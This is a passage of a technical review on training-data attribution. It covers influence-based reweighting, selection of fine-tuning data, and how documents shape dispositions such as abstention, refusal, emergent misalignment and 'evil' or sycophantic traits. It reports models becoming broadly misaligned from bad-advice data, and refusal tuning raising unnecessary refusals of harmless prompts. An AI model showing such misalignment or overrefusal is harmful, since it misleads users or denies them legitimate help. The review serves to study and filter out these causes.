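Group-level influences can also guide the choice of training data. For example, Nahin and colleagues compute the influence of training examples on each class. Giving more weight to examples that help every class, or less to those that hurt every class, should improve all classes at once.

A joint improvement may be possible even if every example involves a trade-off. Influences of (+5, −2) and (−1, +4) add up to (+4, +2), so giving both examples more weight should help both classes. Nahin and colleagues argue that, with two classes, joint improvement is no longer possible when every example helps one class by about as much as it hurts the other.

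Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives the exact condition for improving any number of groups at once. Some small reweighting of the documents improves every group unless there are non-negative group weights, not all zero, that make every document's weighted average score zero. The two-class condition is the case of equal group weights. With thousands of documents and noisy scores, such weights almost never exist, so the linear estimate nearly always predicts that all groups can improve together. Only retraining can show whether the improvement is real and large enough to matter.

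Nahin and colleagues first checked that the class-level scores predict the effects of retraining. They removed the 10% of examples that most helped a class, or the 10% that most hurt it, retrained, and measured the accuracy of every class. Over all pairs of targeted and measured classes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.8, both on CIFAR-10 and on texts labeled by emotion. Only 10 of the 100 pairs on CIFAR-10 pair a class with itself, too few to produce such a high correlation alone, so the scores must also predict effects on other classes. Some of those effects may have a simple cause, though. A model trained on fewer cats probably labels fewer pictures as cats, which would help its accuracy on dogs.

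The reweighting method uses linear programming to choose a weight for each example, maximizing the predicted benefit to a few target classes while keeping the predicted benefit to every class above a threshold. A genetic algorithm searches for good thresholds. It trains for one epoch (a pass through the data) with the weights that each candidate produces, and favors candidates that improve the target classes with the least harm to other classes.

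In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy on two weak classes rose from 69.9% to 81.1% and from 66.7% to 74.3% after an epoch with the new weights, while accuracy on five other classes fell by up to 2.8 points. But these changes are relative to the previous epoch, and another ordinary epoch might have produced some of the gain. For the last epoch, Nahin and colleagues give results with and without the weights. With them, two of the four target classes ended 2.4 and 3.3 points above ordinary training, and the other two ended 1.5 and 2.1 points below it.

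The effects were larger in a test on part of ImageNet with 11 broad classes. Accuracy on the four target classes ended 4.2 to 13.1 points higher than with ordinary training, but accuracy on three others ended 6.3 to 9.8 points lower. The weights clearly move accuracy between classes, but the evidence that they can help some classes without harming others is much weaker.

### Choosing examples for neglected tasks

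Language-model developers face a similar problem when they select fine-tuning data for several tasks. *LESS* (2024) describes a method that selects data for one target task by comparing the gradients of training examples with those of a few task examples. In its experiments, models trained on the selected 5% of the data scored 2 to 5 points higher than models trained on a random 5%, and often higher than models trained on the full dataset.

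The instruction-tuning study by Dai and colleagues applied LESS to seven tasks at once, covering code, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and following instructions. For several tasks, LESS averages a training example's influence within each task and ranks the example by its highest task average. Dai and colleagues compared it with random choice and with their own algorithm, BIDS. These are average scores over the seven tasks:

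| Model and share of data | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 5% | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 10% | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 15% | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

LESS did worse than random choice in two of the three Llama comparisons, apparently because influence scores were much larger for some tasks than for others. They were highest for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although the training data consisted mostly of mathematics, code and logic. At 10% of the data, LESS chose more examples for MMLU than for any other task, yet the model scored 64.7 on it, compared with 64.9 after random selection. The model lost 3 points on the logic benchmark. High influence scores for a task evidently don't mean the model has much left to learn there.

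Answer length may explain part of the difference in scale. MMLU has the shortest answers, and across six of the seven tasks, shorter answers went with higher average influence. But there was no clear relationship within tasks, so length can't be the whole explanation.

BIDS first standardizes the scores for each validation item, then selects training examples one at a time. At each step, it computes the average influence of the already selected examples on each item. It then adds the remaining example whose influence exceeds that average by the most on any single item. This usually favors items on which the selected examples have low average influence.

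With Llama, standardizing added 0.1 to 0.7 points and the step-by-step selection added another 0.3 to 0.4. At 5% and 10%, most of the remaining gain over random choice came from a few tasks, especially the instruction-following benchmark. At 15%, that benchmark improved by 3.8 points while the other six tasks together lost 1.4. Training for four epochs on the 15% that BIDS selected gave an average of 47.1, slightly above the 46.9 from one epoch on all the data, but training on all the data was better on five of the seven tasks.

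BIDS can select examples that hurt a task. Suppose the current selection has average influences of 2 and 0 on two items. A candidate with influences (3, 1) exceeds the average by 1 on both items. A candidate with (−4, 2) exceeds it by 2 on the second item, so BIDS ranks it higher even though it hurts the first item. Subtracting each item's mean has no effect after the first choice, because this subtracts the same constant from both the candidate's score and the selection's average. The rule therefore uses only relative influence, and an example that hurts an item can look helpful if the examples already selected hurt it more.

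Selecting data for one task at a time can still do worse than random choice. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples separately for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. Ranking by ordinary influence averaged 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random choice, and did worse than random choice on six tasks. LESS averaged 61.2, beating random choice on four tasks but doing very badly on a set of algebra problems. Adding the second-order term, which penalizes examples similar to those already selected, raised the average to 66.9 and beat random choice on every task. The highest-scoring examples are often nearly redundant, so training on them can help less than training on a more varied set with lower scores.

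### Reading a failed removal test

Documents may still matter even if removing them doesn't change the model's behavior on either group of prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the average log-probability of abstaining over 300 such questions. They then changed the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600 examples, one set at a time, and retrained four open models with the data in a fixed order.

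Deleting the examples or doubling their weight didn't reliably beat doing the same to random examples. Sometimes abstention moved in the wrong direction, and neither larger weights nor larger sets made the effects more consistent. Rewriting the replies worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each example's prompt and replaced its reply with a short abstention, which gave these rates of abstention on unanswerable questions:

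| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained more often on answerable questions, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Replacing the replies with statements of willingness to comply made the models abstain less often.

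The ranking clearly found examples that teach abstention well when rewritten, but it is less clear that it got their signs right. In three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised abstention more than rewriting the top-ranked ones, and ranking by absolute score worked about as well for choosing examples to rewrite as ranking by signed score. Examples at both ends tended to involve questions that are hard or impossible to answer. A large score, positive or negative, seems to identify relevant examples. Reweighting tests whether the sign is right, and it gave inconsistent results.

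For a suspected reversal, successful rewriting would therefore show that the documents' prompts are relevant to the behavior. It wouldn't show that the original documents raise the behavior on one group of prompts and lower it on the other, because a rewritten document has a different gradient and its influence may have a different sign.

A similar experiment on refusal shows why the groups still need separate measurements. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on refusals of 300 harmful prompts and rewrote the top ones as refusals. OLMo 2 7B's score on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts then rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. They suggest that their broad set of target prompts caused the trade-off. Influence scores for harmless prompts might have helped them avoid examples that raise refusal on both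 groups, though they didn't test this.

Removal can also fail because the rest of the data teach the same behavior, or because the model had already learned it. In the OLMo study by Rosser and Lee, fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the broad behaviors that filtering had failed to remove. The main exception was refusal, which didn't increase after training on coding problems alone but appeared when they added the documents their methods had linked to it. Adding suspected documents to a dataset that lacks the behavior can therefore reveal an effect that other documents would hide in a removal test.

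Before concluding that a mixed-sign set is inert, it's worth checking whether the confidence intervals rule out the predicted changes. An interval from −6 to +4 points, for example, doesn't rule out a fall of 5. A positive control can also help researchers tell whether a failure comes from the scores or from the test itself. They could plant documents that teach refusal of dangerous requests and compliance with harmless ones, then check whether removing them produces the expected reversal. Rosser and Lee used planted bad advice as a control of this kind. Removal worked well when a language model chose the documents, but EK-FAC's choices barely beat random ones.

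## What studies of model dispositions have found

No published study appears to report the sign of each document's influence on each prompt for a disposition such as refusal or misalignment. Researchers nearly always publish only pooled scores, so readers have to infer how much influence varies between prompts from other results, such as whether a ranking made with one set of prompts also works on another. For emergent misalignment, averaging seems to lose little information that matters for filtering. Experiments on refusal, Wikipedia edits and grammar found effects that differ much more between groups of prompts.

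### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence for averaging comes from Paulo and colleagues, whose filtering experiments moved the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40% or 55%. They also sorted the examples by score, split the list into tenths and trained a model on each tenth. Misalignment generally rose with the scores, including between the top and bottom fifths of the ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

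The relationship between score and misalignment looked nearly the same whether the scores came from 22, 36 or all 44 questions, and this held for bad advice about careers, cars and education. Paulo and colleagues also computed scores separately for questions about everyday advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. Each group's ranking predicted misalignment on the other two groups almost as well as the matching group's ranking did. Filtering for one group did not make the answers to another group worse, as could happen if the documents that caused bad answers about medical emergencies improved the model's answers about ruling the world.

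One plausible reason is that some examples teach bad advice more strongly than others. Training on only the lowest-scoring 20% of the data also cut the rate of bad answers on the training topic itself, from about 95% to just under 80%. Many of the top-ranked career examples are absurd. One tells a customer service representative to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The bottom-ranked examples are often milder, such as recommending an introductory course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one. Training on blatantly bad advice could easily raise misalignment on every question.

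### How much disagreement a stable ranking allows

Stable rankings are weaker evidence about individual entries than they seem. Suppose each entry in the influence matrix is the sum of two parts, one that the document has on every prompt and one that is specific to the prompt. Suppose also that both parts are independent and normally distributed around zero. The results then depend on how much of an entry's variance comes from the shared part:

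| Shared part of the variance | Correlation of scores from 22 questions with scores from all 44 | Transfer between two groups of 15 questions | Entries with the opposite sign to the document's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.92 | 63% | 39% |
| 50% | 0.99 | 94% | 25% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 99% | 10% |

Transfer here means how much filtering with group B's scores affects group A, as a percentage of the effect of filtering with group A's own scores.

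Scores from half the questions agree closely with scores from all of them even when the shared part is small, because prompt-specific parts mostly average out and the two sets have 22 questions in common. Transfer between groups is a harder test. Paulo and colleagues found only a small advantage for the matching group, which suggests a sizable shared part, perhaps as large as in the last two rows. But with a shared part of 50%, using the wrong group's questions would reduce the filtering effect by only 6%, while a quarter of all entries would still have the opposite sign from their document's average. Some of those reversals would be estimation noise, which can't be separated from real differences using the transfer results.

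Even the sign of the average score is uncertain for many documents. Scores from different seeds correlate at 0.75 to 0.85, so if they are roughly normal around zero, 18% to 23% of documents would change sign from one seed to the next. Most of these would be near the middle of the ranking, where mistakes matter little for filtering. The results therefore support using the scores to choose large sets from the top and bottom much more than they support calling any particular document harmful or protective.

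Pooled scores don't always work this well. In the abstention study by Luo and colleagues, deleting the highest- or lowest-scoring examples had no consistent effect. Their 300 target prompts were mainly two kinds of unanswerable question, those with no known answer and those based on a false premise. If the two kinds have different influence profiles, pooling them could have weakened the scores, but other differences between this study and the one by Paulo and colleagues could also explain the result. Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a varied dataset, while Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a dataset in which every example was bad advice. Luo and colleagues also scored only the log-probability of an abstaining reply, while Paulo and colleagues used a contrast between good and bad replies.

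### Replacing the prompts with an internal direction

Kowal and colleagues take the idea of a shared cause further. Their method, Concept Influence, asks which documents strengthen a model's internal signal for a trait, instead of which ones make particular replies more likely. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a vector of activations, $a(x)$. Earlier research found directions in these vectors that correspond to traits such as being "evil" or sycophantic. If $v$ is such a direction, the behavior score for prompt $q$ is $v^\top a(x_q)$, and in the notation used so far its influence matrix is

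$$Y_{qi} = -\,\nabla_\theta\bigl(v^\top a(x_q)\bigr)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

The rows can still differ, because a change in the parameters can move the activations differently on each prompt. Kowal and colleagues also derive faster versions by making two simplifications. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix, and they assume that training on a document moves the activations on a test prompt in the same way as it moves the activations on the document. This leaves

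$$Y_{qi} \approx -\,v^\top \nabla_a \ell_i$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the prompt, so every row of the table is the same and no document can have mixed signs. In practice, "projection difference" approximates this score by comparing the activations for the training reply with those for the model's own reply to the same prompt. The "vector filter" takes even less compute because it uses only the activations for the training reply.

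Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics with mistakes. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a language model judge how evil its replies were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The faster versions also beat influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, which resembled the test questions. On the mathematics, the faster versions were unreliable, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples.

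Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and about 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

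A table with identical rows can therefore be good enough for filtering. But in the four test datasets, a method could do well by separating the bad half from the harmless half, which doesn't require information about individual prompts. Paulo and colleagues found that on a similar mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without attribution, ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with about 92% for EK-FAC. Filtering with either one changed the misalignment rate by similar amounts, with EK-FAC slightly ahead.

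Concept Influence assumes that one direction represents the trait on every prompt. If a model can be sycophantic in two unrelated ways, a single direction may represent only one of them, or a mixture. Activation along that direction can also rise without a matching change in the replies. On three of the four datasets, Concept Influence scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 with ordinary influence scores, so the two methods evidently measure somewhat different things. Concept Influence's better filtering is a good reason to use its scores, but not evidence that the rows of the original table agree.

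### Refusal of harmful and harmless prompts

Refusal is a harder case for averaging because developers want it to depend on the prompt. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied refusal in Llama 3.2 3B with 200 fine-tuning pairs. Half of the pairs were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests with helpful answers.

One study approximated the model's behavior with a linear regression on 75 sparse autoencoder features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The regression predicted the log-probability that the model would begin its reply with "I can't". The study then took a single training step on each training pair, measured how the features and the log-probability changed on every test prompt, and calculated the resulting change in the regression weights. With $W$ for the original weights and $\Delta W_i$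 for the change, the score of pair $i$ is $W^\top \Delta W_i$. A positive score means that the pair reinforces the existing weights, but not necessarily that it raises refusal, since many of the largest weights predict compliance.

The scores of the 200 training pairs had a rank correlation of 0.86 between two sets of harmful prompts. Scores from a third set, half harmful and half harmless, had correlations of only 0.63 to 0.72 with those from the first two. This suggests that adding harmless prompts changes which training pairs appear to matter, but the comparison probably overstates the effect. Habibi and colleagues made the second harmful set by balancing refused and answered prompts, so it overlaps heavily with the first, and two separate harmful sets might have had a lower correlation. Rankings were also much less stable with sets of 2,000 prompts.

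Individual pairs often affected the features in different ways. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog shifted the weight on violent scenes toward refusal, as expected. It also shifted the weight on descriptions of religious and ethnic groups toward refusal, and the weight on copyright permissions toward compliance. This resembles a mixed-sign document, but a regression weight can change in a different direction from the model's behavior on individual prompts. For example, the weight on a feature can fall even if refusal rises on every prompt, when refusal rises less where that feature is active. The regression also only roughly approximates the model's behavior. It correctly classified 64% to 70% of test prompts as refused or answered, compared with 50% to 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

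Retraining gives a clearer view of what an average can hide here. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs, and on two smaller sets that left out pairs whose effects looked wrong for their labels. One removed 86 pairs automatically by score, and the other removed 34 refusal pairs after human review. A language model then judged replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

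| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 | 85% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 pairs removed by score | 96 | 36 | 80% |
| 34 pairs removed after review | 96 | 28 | 84% |

Fine-tuning on all 200 pairs lowered overall accuracy by 5.5 points, with a gain of 23 points on harmful prompts and a loss of 34 points on harmless ones. The model refused more often in both groups, even though half of the pairs taught it to comply, so the effect of the data is mixed when measured by accuracy but not when measured by refusal.

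The model was less likely to refuse harmless prompts after Habibi and colleagues removed 34 refusal pairs. This is encouraging, but removing any 34 refusal pairs might have had the same effect. They didn't compare the result with random removal, and used only one seed.

### Edits that matter on one topic

Some documents affect one group of prompts and have almost no effect on another. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

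Brazilek and colleagues first compared 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles, using TrackStar, a method based on gradient similarity, with Llama 3.1 8B. Edited sections made up 68% of the top five documents for the welfare questions and 52% for the general ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also report a count by individual question, which is rare. Edited sections made up most of the top five for 64 of the 80 welfare questions, compared with about 40 expected by chance.

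They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random control passages from Wikipedia, and computed exact influences with MAGIC under five different data orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions were all edited sections, compared with four to six of the top ten for the general questions. The average edited section also helped the model predict answers to welfare questions more than the average control passage did, and this gap was 6 to 30 times as large as the gap on general questions.

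Averaging over all 170 questions would roughly halve the lead that the edits have on the welfare questions, because their average effect on the general questions was close to zero rather than reversed. A separate test did find a slight trade-off. Training only on the edits cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 11.9 to 8.4 on the welfare text but raised it from 15.5 to 16.1 on the control text. Training only on the control text produced the opposite pattern. Brazilek and colleagues treat the small increases as essentially no change.

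The study measured how well models predict text, and Brazilek and colleagues say the link to what a chatbot says in conversation still needs testing. Measuring conversation instead could change which documents matter. The edits that most consistently ranked near the top contained concrete, dated details, such as a company's commitment to stop buying eggs from caged hens. But in *Assert, don't describe* (2026), which tested models' reasoning about animal welfare, moralized and evaluative language shifted the models more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios.

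### Do influential documents contain the property?

So far, the differences between groups of prompts are easiest to explain if influential documents are about the behavior in question. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this assumption in a setting where the right answer was partly known. They trained small language models on text with and without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test items that the model answered correctly only when trained on those sentences, then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each item contained the pattern or fact.

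With the largest training set and the best of three attribution methods, the share was up to 86% for sentences with "there is" or "there are" and a quantifier. It was at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. A simple keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives every time, so their low share doesn't mean the training data lacked good examples.

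Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require a word that agrees with the subject. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only Paris could make "Paris" a more likely answer in general, which would help when Paris is the right answer and hurt when it is a plausible wrong one.

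The retraining results fit this explanation. Removing the sentences that supported 3,221 facts lowered the model's accuracy on those facts from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 103 facts. But Sindlinger and colleagues report that 261 facts went from right to wrong, so roughly 158 must have gone from wrong to right if both figures count the same facts. They attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw may choose Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. A sentence about Warsaw would then have positive influence on a question about Poland and negative influence on one about the Czech Republic.

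This is the most direct evidence of reversals in any of these studies, though it concerns facts rather than a disposition. There was only one model of each kind, and the two saw their training data in different orders, so some facts would probably have changed in both directions even if the data had been identical. A second model trained on the full data is needed as a control to show how many.

Dai and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for grammar. After each removal, they retrained with the same initialization and data order and measured accuracy on all 15 grammatical phenomena, not only the targeted one. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the targeted phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others. An average over all 15 would show a typical drop of about one point. Among the untargeted phenomena, related ones lost 2.2 points on average and unrelated ones lost 0.4. They leave open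 whether sentences that support one phenomenon also interfere with others, and suggest testing this by looking for negative influences.

### One shared direction or many local causes

These findings fit two different pictures of how training data produce a disposition. On the first, training moves the model along one main direction, such as toward giving bad advice, and documents differ mainly in how far they push it. On the second, the disposition is a collection of separate habits that different documents teach. The two pictures predict different influence matrices:

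| | One shared direction | Many local causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between rows | Positive for nearly all pairs of prompts | High within small groups, near zero between them |
| Patterns in the unit-length rows | One large pattern with prompt weights of the same sign | Many patterns, each with large weights on a few prompts |
| Most influential documents | Uniform | Specialists |
| Prompt-averaged score | A good guide to every prompt | Diluted, and dependent on the mix of prompts |
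| Removing the top documents for one group | Changes every group | Changes mainly that group |

The transfer between question groups in emergent misalignment fits the view that a disposition has shared causes across prompts. The Wikipedia edits, the grammar experiments, and the factual questions whose profiles Ruis and colleagues found to be mostly unrelated fit the view that different prompts have separate causes. The difference may come from the training data as much as from the behavior. Bad career advice consists of thousands of variations on one theme, and a model fine-tuned on it briefly has little opportunity to learn separate habits. The same disposition could well have causes that differ more between prompts if a model acquired it from millions of varied documents. The emergent misalignment results are therefore weak evidence about models that pick up bad behavior from ordinary training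 data.

Reversals should be rare under either picture. Under a shared direction, documents have the same sign on nearly every prompt, and under local causes they have little effect outside their own group. Reversals require another factor, such as competition between answers or a behavior that should differ between groups of prompts. They are likely to occur with refusal, as in the six-prompt example. But the fine-tuning results from Habibi and colleagues show that a dataset that teaches both refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones can still raise refusal on both, so reversals may not occur even there.

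Habibi and colleagues also came closest to measuring the table of per-prompt influences directly. For their mixed-set scores, they measured how one training step on each of 200 pairs changed the log-probability of refusal on each of 5,000 prompts. This produced a million signed entries, though for a single step rather than a full training run. They published only the regression results. For emergent misalignment, the 44 questions that Paulo and colleagues used would be enough to compare averaged scores with per-prompt scores, and keeping the questions' gradients separate would take little extra computation. Any sign reversals that appeared in several seeds could then be checked with the removal test for groups of prompts.
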